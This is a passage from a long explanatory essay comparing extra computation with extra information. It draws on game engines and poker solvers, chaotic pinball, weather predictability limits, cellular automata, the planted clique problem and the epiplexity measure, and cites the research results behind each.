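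Jones also measured how much computation during a game could be replaced by computation during training. On the 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training allowed a program to reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the search, until there was no search left to remove. Search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise. Training is therefore the better use of computation for a program that will play many games, because it is done once and reduces the search needed for every move.

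In practice, more search can only partly make up for a smaller network. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* also tested a much smaller network trained to imitate the full one. With 100,000 searches per move, the small network reached 2,873 points, still well below the 3,114 that the full network reached with 10,000.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that strength in Connect Four and Pentago also grew predictably with training computation. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the general relationship as linear in the logarithm of computation, so each further gain of 100 points requires multiplying computation by the same factor. It adds that chess engines may keep improving over many more orders of magnitude of computation, although they long ago had enough to beat any human.

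### The ceiling of perfect play

In Hex, the curves flatten when a program reaches perfect play, because more calculation cannot improve its result. Programs have also reached perfect play in checkers. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. The computers worked backwards from positions with few pieces and forwards from the opening until the two analyses met, which let them skip most of the positions in between.

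A program with the solution to checkers can never lose from the starting position, and a faster computer would not help it beat an opponent who also plays perfectly. Information about which drawn positions confuse fallible players could still help it beat them more often, but the rules don't contain it.

Nobody has solved chess, but top programs may be close to perfect play. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) puts the share of draws at about 65–75% among elite human players and 95% among the best engines. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) reports that when Stockfish played itself at restricted strength, draws rose from 1.1% of games at a setting of 1,320 points to 16.2% at 2,500. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) finds that draws are nearly inevitable at the highest ratings in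 correspondence chess, where players may take weeks over a move and can usually consult engines.

We would expect this if chess is a draw with perfect play, but it is not a proof. Two programs with the same blind spot could draw every game and both miss a forced win.

Chess engines can draw most of their games and still have more to calculate. The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship start games from positions that favour one side, and each engine plays both sides. In a report on an earlier season, the African Chess Confederation explains that engines had become so strong that only such openings could separate them. In the final that ended in April 2026, Stockfish won 41 games, drew 36 and lost 23 against a program called Reckless, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

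The apparent value of computation also depends on the opening. With equal time in the longer games, Stockfish 17 was 164 points stronger than Stockfish 14 from unbalanced openings but only 72 points stronger from balanced ones. When the developers gave the older program eight times as much time, 92% of the paired games from balanced openings finished level. Better calculation now seldom changes the result from the normal starting position, but it often does in harder positions.

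### Poker

Poker players hold private cards, and studying the rules doesn't reveal the opponent's hand. In *heads-up limit Texas hold'em*, two players bet fixed amounts on two private cards each and five shared ones. The game has about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ possible states, far fewer than checkers, yet it wasn't solved until 2015. Many states look the same to a player, so she can't pick the best move for each one. She has to choose one way of playing for each group of states she can't tell apart, called an *information set*.

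Good play also requires some randomness. Suppose the pot holds 2 chips, and on the last round a player may bet 1 more. Her hand is either unbeatable or worthless, and her opponent cannot tell which. If he calls, he loses 1 chip to the unbeatable hand and wins 3 from a bluff, so calling breaks even when a quarter of her bets are bluffs. If she bluffs less often, he should always fold, and if more often, always call. At one quarter, he cannot take advantage of her by either calling or folding. A strategy that chooses between actions at random, with fixed probabilities, is a *mixed strategy*.

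Her bluffing rate and his best response form part of a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent.

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes how a strategy close to equilibrium was computed for the whole game, a result first announced in 2015. The program, Cepheus, played both sides. For every information set, it kept a running total of the *regret* for each action, which is how much better it would have done by choosing that action instead. In the next round of self-play, it chose among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their totals. It also reset negative totals to zero, so that an action that had looked bad could return as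 soon as it proved useful. As the rounds continued, the two sides' strategies approached equilibrium.

The computation took 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each, or about 900 core-years. An opponent who knew the resulting strategy completely and responded perfectly could gain less than one thousandth of a *big blind* (the standard unit of stakes) per hand. Even if this opponent played 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years, the results would not reliably show that the strategy was imperfect, so Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially solved".

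Computation therefore produced a strategy that hardly anyone can exploit, but it did not reveal the opponent's cards. Cepheus still folds hands that would have won and calls bets that it loses, and another 900 core-years of computation would not prevent this. Here R is below F, and only seeing the cards would close the gap.

Cepheus also doesn't take into account a second kind of missing information, which is how its opponent tends to play. Its equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, but it can win far less than a strategy tailored to a particular one. Against Hyperborean, a program from 2009, Cepheus won about 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand. An opponent designed with full knowledge of Hyperborean's strategy would have won about 441 thousandths. Against the other programs from 2007 to 2011, Cepheus won between 8 and 27 thousandths per hand, while a tailored opponent could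 have won more than 100 from each.

Since then, programs have mastered games with much more hidden information. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, a game in which players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the game's most decorated player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, which plays a version of chess with most of the opponent's pieces hidden. Obscuro reached superhuman strength on consumer hardware by combining Stockfish's evaluation of positions with a search designed for hidden information.

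Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online war game for seven days on four graphics chips. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, but they still won 26% and 36% of the games. The program probably lost some of those games because of information it could not see and others because of mistakes that more training would remove, but the scores alone don't show how many losses had each cause.

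### Matching pennies

The value of knowing an opponent's habits is easiest to measure in a game with almost nothing to calculate. In *matching pennies*, Ann and Bob each turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal their coins at the same time. Ann wins a dollar from Bob if the coins match and pays him a dollar if they differ.

If Bob mixes evenly, Ann wins half the time whatever she does and earns zero on average. If Bob plays heads 60% of the time, she can play heads every round and earn an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or 20 cents a round. Suppose Ann must pay 10 cents a round to play, and Bob is one of these two types. She should play only if he favours heads. How long would she need to watch him play other people before deciding?

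Suppose she wants at most a 5% chance of error in either case. The number of heads in n rounds varies around its average with a standard deviation of √(n × p × (1 − p)), where p is the probability of heads. For a 5% error, her dividing line must lie 1.645 standard deviations above the average for an even mixer and 1.645 below the average for a 60% player. The two averages are 0.1n apart, so

0.1n = 1.645 × (√0.25 + √0.24) × √n,

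which gives n ≈ 265. Ann should watch 265 rounds and play if she sees at least 146 heads.

Statisticians have proved that, for a fixed number of rounds, no other test can lower one of the two error rates without raising the other. She learns nothing more from the order of the heads and tails, for example. She can save time by checking after each round and stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which takes about 130 rounds on average. Thinking about when to stop helps her, but this procedure is the best possible, so a faster computer would not reduce the number further. If Bob's bias were only 51%, a test with a fixed number of rounds would need about 27,000.

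So far Bob has played with a fixed probability and ignored Ann, but a rational opponent would react to her. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, consider what happens when both players try to predict each other without knowing exactly what the other wants.

In their example, the players compete once a day for a treat, such as an ice cream cone or a bag of chips, and neither knows how much the other likes each treat. Suppose Bob has been alternating between heads and tails, and Ann predicts that he will play tails next. She should then play tails for certain. But if Bob predicts well, he will foresee this and play heads, which makes Ann's prediction wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them intends to choose at random.

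A rational player will choose at random only if both actions look exactly equally good. If Bob thinks Ann will play heads with probability 0.127, for instance, he will choose at random only if his tastes for the four treats make his two actions equally good at exactly that probability. His tastes could take any value in a continuous range, but the past rounds allow only a finite number of different predictions, so the chance that his tastes make the actions equally good at one of them is zero. At least one player must therefore be predicting badly.

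This argument applies to players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young's theorem extends the result to players who plan ahead. It covers repeated two-player games with slightly uncertain payoffs in which, as in matching pennies, every equilibrium requires each player to randomize over all available actions. If perfectly rational players learn only from each other's observed actions, then for almost all payoffs at least one of them never learns to predict the other, whatever learning method they use. The error need not occur in every round. Foster and Young write in the abstract that the predicted probabilities differ substantially from the true ones "a positive fraction of the time".

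Even when the theorem holds, such players may be predictable to an outside observer, who might find that heads comes up at a steady rate over many rounds while the players keep mispredicting each other. The theorem also depends on the players not knowing each other's payoffs. In the version played for dollars, both know that the only equilibrium is an even mix, so each can correctly predict the other's probabilities, though not the other's next play. In the version with treats, they don't know each other's tastes, and neither longer calculation nor a longer record of play is guaranteed to reveal them.

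## Cellular automata and hidden cliques: information that is present but too costly to extract

The rule and starting state of a cellular automaton determine everything that will ever happen in it, and both can fit on a page. Working out what it will do may still take more computation than anyone can carry out. Similarly, in some statistical problems the data contain the answer, but no known method can extract it in a reasonable time.

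### Elementary cellular automata

An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. All the cells change at once, and each cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns, from 111 down to 000, so a rule is a list of eight new values, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them by reading each list as a binary number. *Threshold-based Network Structural Dynamics* (2021) gives the list for Rule 110 as 01101110.

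*A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) states the same rule in words. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Starting from a single 1 in a row of 0s, the pattern grows to the left as 11, 111, 1101 and 11111, and soon becomes much more intricate.

Some intricate patterns are easy to predict. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. A random starting row stays random-looking, but we can predict later rows without computing every step in between. After 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right started as 1. The same holds for every power of two, and by combining such jumps we can find a cell's value after a million steps from only 128 of the starting cells.

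Wolfram suggested that many other automata have no shortcut. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2004) calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no algorithm can find its state after a million steps faster than by working through all million. Wolfram sorted automata by whether they settle down, form periodic or nested patterns, look random, or mix random and periodic behaviour. He conjectured that most automata in the last two groups are irreducible.

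Taken literally, the definition rules out every elementary automaton. A programmer can calculate in advance the middle ten cells that each of the billion possible 30-cell strings produces after ten steps, store the results, and then jump ten steps at a time. A useful definition has to ignore constant-factor speedups like this.

### Problems that resist parallel computing

Complexity theory offers a firmer version. A cell's value after t steps depends on three cells one step earlier, five cells two steps earlier, and so on, so direct simulation needs t² updates, or a million for a thousand steps. A computer with a processor for every cell could do them in a thousand rounds, since each step depends on the one before. *Life Without Death is P-complete* (2018) gives the corresponding running times for automata in any number of dimensions.

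For some problems, more processors can reduce a thousand rounds to a few dozen. A parallel computer can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. NC is the class of problems that a reasonable number of processors can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the *logarithm* of the problem's size. P, which includes all of NC, is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size itself.

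A problem in P is *P-complete* if a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. Cook had already shown that Rule 110 can imitate any computer if its starting row encodes the program, but his construction seemed to need exponentially more time than the computer it imitated. Neary and Woods proved their result by showing that Rule 110 can do this with only polynomially more time.

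Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved that P and NC differ. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) claims that finding a cell's value under Rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence, which is more than the P-completeness proof shows. That proof is evidence only against extreme shortcuts. Even if P and NC differ, P-completeness would not rule out a method that predicted a million steps in a thousand rounds.

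If an agent has to predict such a process and already has a processor for every cell, a thousand times as many processors may not help, but processors that run twice as fast would halve the time the prediction takes.

Running an automaton backwards, to decide whether a given row could have come from some earlier row t steps before, may be harder still. A proposed earlier row can be checked by running the rule forwards, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length. Wolfram's book, on Wolfram Science, predicts without proof that questions about the possible outcomes of Rule 30 are *NP-complete*, which would make them as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

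### Summaries that are easier to predict

Forecasters seldom need the value of every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for simple rules that govern summaries of an automaton's cells, a technique called *coarse-graining*. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and gave each block a label. A labelling works if the current labels alone determine the labels N steps later. A forecaster can then discard the individual cell values at the start and still get every later label right.

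Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If we divide the row into blocks of three and label a block "full" when all its cells are 1, then a block is full three steps later only if it and both its neighbouring blocks are full now. The labels therefore follow Rule 128, and the forecaster can predict them without simulating anything. A block will be full after 3 million steps if it and the million blocks on either side all start full. Predicting the exact row, however, might require simulating all 3 million steps.

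Israeli and Goldenfeld found working summaries for 240 of the 256 rules, but a summary can be as complicated as the original, so this doesn't mean that all 240 rules are predictable. Rule 110 has a predictable summary only because the block 01010 can appear in its starting row but never afterwards. A forecaster who tracks only that block can safely predict that it will be absent. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this trivial. The summary of Rule 146 is also less useful than it sounds. In a random starting row, a block and both its neighbours are all full only once in 512 cases, so the forecast is nearly always "not full".

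They did show that an irreducible process can have a more interesting summary, though they had to build the example. In it, each cell holds two values, one following Rule 110 and the other Rule 128, so a forecaster who cares only about the second can ignore the first. They found no summary for the other 16 rules, including Rule 30, and didn't know whether the cause was their limited computing power or something deeper.

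Whether irreducibility matters to a decision depends on what has to be predicted. Someone betting on a single cell of Rule 146 may have to run the whole simulation, while someone betting on a full block doesn't. Weather forecasters similarly give up detail when they predict averages over large volumes of air.

### The planted clique problem

Predicting a cell of Rule 110 is feasible for a few thousand steps. The *planted clique problem*, which *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for planted clique* (2015) traces to work by Jerrum and Kučera in the 1990s, seems to be much harder.

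Suppose a bank has a million accounts, and a coin toss decides whether each pair is linked. A fraud ring then picks 40 accounts at random and adds every missing link between them. The ring is now a *clique*, a set of nodes that all link to each other. An investigator sees all the links and has to find the ring.

The data are almost certainly enough to identify the clique. A clique of 40 accounts contains 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 links, and the chance that 40 given accounts are all linked by luck is 2⁻⁷⁸⁰, or about 10⁻²³⁵. There are about 10¹⁹² ways to choose 40 accounts from a million, so the expected number of accidental cliques of this size is about 10⁻⁴³. In general, a hidden clique is identifiable in principle once it has more than about 2 log₂ n members, where n is the number of nodes. For a million nodes, this threshold is about 40.

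But the investigator can't examine 10¹⁹² sets. Much better exhaustive searches exist, though their running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n. She might instead count each account's links. An ordinary account has about 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500. Belonging to a ring of 40 adds about 20 links, far too few to notice, while a ring of 1,000 adds about 500.

Even then the counts for members and non-members overlap, and she would need a ring of roughly 9,000 to separate them reliably by counting alone. Methods that combine weak evidence from the whole graph work when the clique has only around √n members, which is 1,000 here.

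Kunisky and Mao (2026) compare these methods and introduce better ones in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*. The previous record for a fast algorithm was a clique of size about 0.607√n, or 607 accounts in the bank example, and the running time was nearly proportional to the number of pairs. Kunisky and Mao reach 0.332√n, or 332 accounts, with a running time that grows roughly as n^2.37.

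Their method assigns +1 to each pair with a link and −1 to each pair without one. It takes a small pattern of connections, multiplies the values along it at every place in the graph where the pattern could go, and adds up the products. Products among ordinary accounts tend to cancel out, but every product inside the ring is +1, so a large enough ring raises the total noticeably.

For smaller cliques, each halving of the clique's size multiplies their bound on the running time by about n, which is a million for the bank. The theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit, so the figures for a million accounts are only a guide to scale. The gap also widens with n. In a graph with a trillion nodes, a clique of about 80 is identifiable in principle, but √n is a million.

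#### What is proved and what is conjectured

Researchers have proved that a clique slightly larger than 2 log₂ n nodes is identifiable and that polynomial-time algorithms can find one of about √n nodes. The *planted clique conjecture* is that no polynomial-time algorithm can even detect a clique of n^(1/2 − ε) nodes or fewer, for any fixed ε above zero. A proof would show that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find the clique.

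In the meantime, researchers have proved that particular families of algorithms fail. In *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem*, Barak, Hopkins and colleagues (2016) studied the *sum-of-squares* hierarchy, a series of increasingly powerful but slower methods for putting an upper limit on the size of the largest clique. In a purely random graph the true maximum is about 2 log₂ n, but they proved that every polynomial-time version of the method gives a limit close to √n, so it can't rule out a much larger clique. Kunisky and Mao list similar results for random local search and several other families.

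One reason for caution is a clustering problem, described in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021), in which an algorithm from a different family beats sum-of-squares. This can happen when the hidden pattern is free of noise, as a planted clique is, since none of its links are missing. The paper gives no concrete reason to think that the same algorithm would find cliques, but it expresses more confidence that a noisy version is hard, where the hidden group is only unusually well connected.

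*Multiple Planted Structures Below √n* (2026) describes planted clique as a standard example of a *statistical-computational gap*, where the data are sufficient to solve the problem but known efficient algorithms fail. Researchers rely on the assumed difficulty of planted clique in cryptography and in arguments that many other statistical problems are hard.

#### An informant

Suppose an informant gives the investigator the names of ten of the 40 members. Only about one in 2¹⁰ ordinary accounts is linked to all ten by chance, so she can narrow her search to the other 30 members and about 980 innocent accounts. The square root of 1,010 is about 32, so a ring of 30 is within the range of fast methods.

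The links already determined the ten names, so the names only save her computation, like the device's answers in the attack on RSA. Some algorithms for the planted clique problem guess a few members and then narrow the search in the same way. With the informant's names, she can skip the guessing.

### Using data to save computation

Extra data can reduce the computation needed even when no single item is as revealing as a name. *SVM Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro, 2008) showed this with *support vector machines*, programs that learn from examples to sort items into two categories. Such a program makes errors for three reasons. No program of its type fits the problem perfectly, it has seen only a limited number of examples, and its training stopped before reaching the best fit to them.

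Say the target error rate is 10%, and the best possible program of this type gets 8%. If the shortage of examples adds 1.9 percentage points, training has to continue until it is within 0.1 points of the optimum. If extra examples reduce the 1.9 points to 1, training can stop 1 point from the optimum, which takes much less time.

Let m₀ be the smallest number of examples with which the target is achievable at all. Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro's bound on the training time with m examples is then proportional to

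1 / (1 − √(m₀/m))².

With 10% more examples than the minimum, the bound is about 460 times its value with unlimited data. With 20% more it is about 130 times that value, and with four times the minimum it is 4 times. Most of the saving therefore comes from the first extra examples. In the paper's experiments on news articles and forest records, 10–20% more data near the minimum cut training time by a factor of about five. On the forest records, roughly four times as much data cut it by a factor of ten.

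The saving depends on the method. Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro used Pegasos, a program that processes one example at a time, so its steps take no longer on a larger dataset. To reach the same accuracy on the news articles, an older program, SVM-Light, took 23 minutes with 330,000 examples and 4.4 hours with 700,000, so discarding the extra examples would have saved its user time.

Chandrasekaran and Jordan (2012), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs via Convex Relaxation*, show how an analyst with more data can switch to a cruder, faster method. *On statistics, computation and scalability* (2013) calls this strategy "algorithmic weakening". One of the problems in the 2012 paper can be illustrated with a thousand people divided into two camps. A table has an entry for every pair, +1 if they belong to the same camp and −1 if they don't. The analyst has several noisy copies of the table,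 averages them, and picks the table closest to the average from a set of candidates.

The most restrictive set keeps out the most noise, but no known algorithm can search it in polynomial time. A looser set includes some impossible tables and lets in more noise, but searching it takes time proportional to p^2.25, where p is the number of entries. Searching a still looser set takes time proportional to only p^1.5. Each looser set needs a constant factor more copies of the table to reach the same accuracy. With a million entries, moving from p^2.25 to p^1.5 divides the work by about 30,000, ignoring constants.

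Chandrasekaran and Jordan prove only that these running times are sufficient, so someone might still find a fast method that needs fewer copies. Extra data can also reduce the total running time only so far, because reading the copies takes time too, and in this example it already takes about as long as the fastest analysis.

Given these results, an agent with limited computing power may want more examples even if those it has already contain the answer. An unlimited reasoner wouldn't need them for this reason, because it could work out the answer from the examples it had.

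### Epiplexity

By Shannon's measure, the informant's ten names add no information for someone who has the full list of links. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for observers with limited computation. It distinguishes between the patterns these observers can learn and whatever still looks random to them.

Consider all the programs that can assign probabilities to possible datasets within a time limit T. If a program P gives the actual data X a probability P(X), then someone who has the program can record the data in about log₂ 1/P(X) bits. A good program makes this number small, but the program itself also takes up space. Let P* be the program with the smallest total,

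|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the datasets that might occur. The *epiplexity* of X is the length of the best program, S_T(X) = |P*|. The *time-bounded entropy* is the remaining part, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a program that treats it as fair needs 10,000 bits to record the results of 10,000 tosses. If adding 50 bits of code to describe the bias reduces the bits needed for recording the results to about 4,690, the total falls to about 4,740. The description of the bias counts towards epiplexity, and the 4,690 bits are time-bounded entropy. For a fair coin, the epiplexity is tiny and the time-bounded entropy is 10,000 bits.

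#### How computation creates information

Finzi and colleagues prove that when a secure pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a million bits, the output has almost a million bits of time-bounded entropy and hardly any epiplexity for an observer limited to polynomial time. In this sense, the generator has created a lot of information, but all of it looks random to that observer and is useless for prediction.

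Other computations create structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of an automaton. The models quickly mastered Rule 15, whose patterns are simple, so it had little epiplexity or entropy. They made no progress on Rule 30, which had high entropy and little epiplexity. They kept improving on Rule 54 as they trained, and it had high epiplexity and some entropy.

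The simplest way to estimate epiplexity is to record a model's prediction error during training and add up how much it exceeds its final level. A model that improves a lot over a long period has learned a lot of structure. A more rigorous method usually gives values several times smaller, but the two tend to rank datasets similarly. Both methods consider only neural networks, so Rule 30's output could still have structure even though it scored low and these models found none.

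More computation can also lower epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row of Rule 54 directly with models that first computed the intermediate rows. With little computation, the direct models did better, probably because they had learned to recognise larger moving shapes and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, because a program with enough computation to apply the rule 48 times needs little other information. An observer with less computing power may therefore need more concepts to predict the same process.

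In another experiment, models had to predict four steps of Rule 30 with h of the starting cells hidden. To do best, they had to learn to infer the hidden cells from the parts of the outcome they had already seen, which the automaton itself never does. The training computation needed to learn this grew exponentially with h.

#### Why the data-processing inequality still holds

The data-processing inequality limits what processed data can reveal about some outside unknown, even to an observer with unlimited computation, whereas epiplexity and time-bounded entropy describe how complicated the data themselves look to a limited observer. Suppose a geologist encodes measurements of a hillside as a row of cells and runs Rule 54 on it for a thousand steps. The resulting rows may be full of structure that could take a model weeks to learn, but they can't contain more information about whether there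 is copper under the hill than the measurements did.

The same applies to the megabytes of chess knowledge in AlphaZero's network, all of which follows from the rules.

Epiplexity also counts every learnable pattern, whether or not it matters to the decision. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, putting the final position either before or after the moves. With the position first, the models had to infer how the game reached it, and the estimated epiplexity was higher. After further training, these models were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but only about as good as the others at solving chess puzzles.

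## Pinball and the weather: chaos, better sensors and the value of control

A programmer can copy the starting row of a cellular automaton exactly, so the only obstacle to predicting it is computation. To predict a rolling ball or the atmosphere, we have to measure its starting state, and every measurement contains some error.

In a *chaotic* system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so two starts that no instrument can tell apart may end quite differently. A forecaster who gets the same readings in both cases has to make the same forecast, and it will be wrong in at least one of them. More computing power cannot change that, although it would help predict a computationally irreducible process whose starting state is known.

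### The prediction horizon

Let δ be the error in the initial measurement. In a chaotic system the error after a time t is about δe^(λt), where λ is the growth rate, known as the *Lyapunov exponent*. Let Δ be the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when δe^(λT) = Δ. Taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

A sensor ten times as precise reduces the measurement error from δ to δ/10, which adds ln 10 / λ to the horizon, however good the sensor was before. If errors double every day, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day, and each tenfold gain in precision adds about 3.3 days. A sensor a thousand times as precise adds about ten days, and one a million times as precise adds about twenty.

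### Pinball

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calculated the prediction horizon for a simplified game of pinball. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm.

Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance b from the disk's centre. It strikes the disk at an angle θ to the perpendicular, where b = R sin θ, and bounces off at the same angle on the other side. Its new path therefore makes an angle of 2θ with the line along which it arrived, so a ball that hits the disk head-on comes straight back. A second ball on a parallel path, further from the centre by a tiny distance db, strikes at an angle larger by dθ, where db = R cos θ dθ. The two balls leave the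 disk in directions that differ by 2dθ. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, this distance is at least

(2L/R) db = 5 db.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If the player places the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error after 12 bounces is 5¹² times as large, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

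The formula gives the same answer. Here λ is ln 5 per bounce, and an error that starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres reaches 2 cm after 11.9 bounces. A player who can place the ball only to within a hundredth of a millimetre can predict 4.7 bounces. Improving that precision 100,000 times, down to the width of an atom, adds only about seven more bounces.

Heninger argues that quantum mechanics rules out any greater precision, because fixing the ball's position more exactly would make its velocity less certain. This limit is too strict for a steel ball of about 80 grams. A rough calculation from the uncertainty principle gives a limit of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which is precise enough to predict about 22 bounces. An atom's width is still a reasonable limit in practice, because the disks are made of vibrating atoms. The correction hardly affects his argument anyway, since a ten-million-fold gain in precision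 adds only ten bounces.

A schoolchild could work out the geometry with a ruler and compass, so the player has almost nothing to gain from more computation. Even a reasoner with unlimited computation, given the same measurements, could give her only probabilities for where the ball would be after 30 bounces.

### Why the atmosphere may be worse

If errors grow at a constant rate, prediction has no final limit. A pinball player could always predict another bounce or two by measuring to another decimal place. This may not be true of the atmosphere, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. An error in the position of a thunderstorm can double within hours, then spread to the forecast of the larger weather system around it.

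The meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied this problem in 1969 with a simplified model of turbulence. An eddy of width ℓ whose air moves at speed v turns over in a time of about ℓ/v, and errors take about as long to spread to eddies twice as wide. In one common kind of turbulence, v is proportional to ℓ^(1/3), so this time is proportional to ℓ^(2/3). Halving the width therefore multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

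For example, suppose an error takes one day to spread from eddies 100 km wide to eddies 200 km wide. It then takes 0.63 days to spread from 50 km to 100 km, 0.40 days from 25 km to 50 km, and so on. A forecaster who installs sensors twice as close together gains less each time. The whole endless series adds up to

1 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 days.

Even an error confined to infinitely small eddies would reach 200 km eddies in under three days. This is the "real" *butterfly effect*, which is stronger than ordinary chaos because the forecast horizon stays below a fixed limit however small the initial error is.

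Whether the real atmosphere behaves this way depends on how its energy is divided between large and small motions. If the energy falls off steeply enough towards the small motions, errors in them grow no faster than elsewhere, and better sensors can keep extending the forecast. Lorenz later acknowledged that his model also left out some processes that drive real weather. Most meteorologists think a finite limit is very likely, but nobody has proved that there is one.

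### Ten days, and perhaps fifteen

Meteorologists usually judge a forecast by its *anomaly correlation*, which compares the predicted departures from normal conditions with the actual ones. A perfect forecast scores 1, and 0.6 is the usual threshold for a useful one. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019) that the best forecasts stayed above 0.6 for about ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier.

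To find out how much further ahead forecasts could reach, the researchers ran the European weather centre's model from six starting dates, three in winter and three in summer. For each date they made ten forecasts whose starting states differed by about as much as the real uncertainty, then repeated them with differences a tenth as large. With the smaller differences, the correlation fell to 0.6 after 13 to 15 days instead of about ten. The smaller errors took three or four days to grow to the size of today's starting errors, and then grew the same way.

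A forecast that began on 24 December 2015 missed a severe cold spell in northern Europe 15 days later. When Zhang and colleagues changed the starting state by only a tenth of the usual uncertainty, the new forecast had slightly warm weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States.

They estimate that cutting the starting error by 20% would add about one day of useful forecasts, halving it would add two, and a tenfold cut would add up to five. If errors grew at a constant rate and halving the starting error added two days, a tenfold cut would add 6.6 days. The returns therefore diminish faster than in pinball.

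Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth of the errors with the equation

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε).

Here ε is the squared error as a fraction of its maximum, a is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems, and b is the rate at which small-scale processes such as thunderstorms feed in new error. The last factor stops the growth when the forecast is no better than a random guess. While ε is still small, we can ignore that factor and solve for the horizon:

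T = (1/a) ln[(Δ + b/a) / (δ + b/a)],

where δ and Δ are now squared errors too. The term b/a acts like an extra starting error that no sensor can remove. Even if δ fell to zero, T would rise only to (1/a) ln(1 + aΔ/b). In the fitted equation, reducing the starting value of ε to one ten-billionth gives almost the same curve as the tenfold cut. Any further improvement in sensors would add hours or even minutes.

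These results come from comparing forecasts with each other, and they assume that the model is perfect. A second model with a finer grid gave similar error growth, though the researchers could run only one pair of forecasts with it. Both models might still be wrong in the same way about how quickly small errors spread. The limit also depends on the kind of weather. In the experiments, features less than 200 km across became unpredictable within three days.

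Forecasters have to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere from scattered readings, so better analysis of the same readings would reduce the starting error, as new instruments would. More computation could therefore close part of the gap between ten days and fifteen. Beyond about fifteen days, if Zhang and colleagues are right, neither better instruments nor better analysis helps much.

### Hindcasts to a month

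Vonich and Hakim (2026) challenge this limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, an AI model that Google DeepMind trained on several decades of records to predict the weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats the process for as long as the user wants.

Vonich and Hakim made *hindcasts*, which are forecasts for dates that have already passed. They started GraphCast from the recorded weather, compared its predictions with what had happened, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They changed the starting state slightly and ran GraphCast again, up to 100 times. At first they fitted two days of weather, then added three days at a time.

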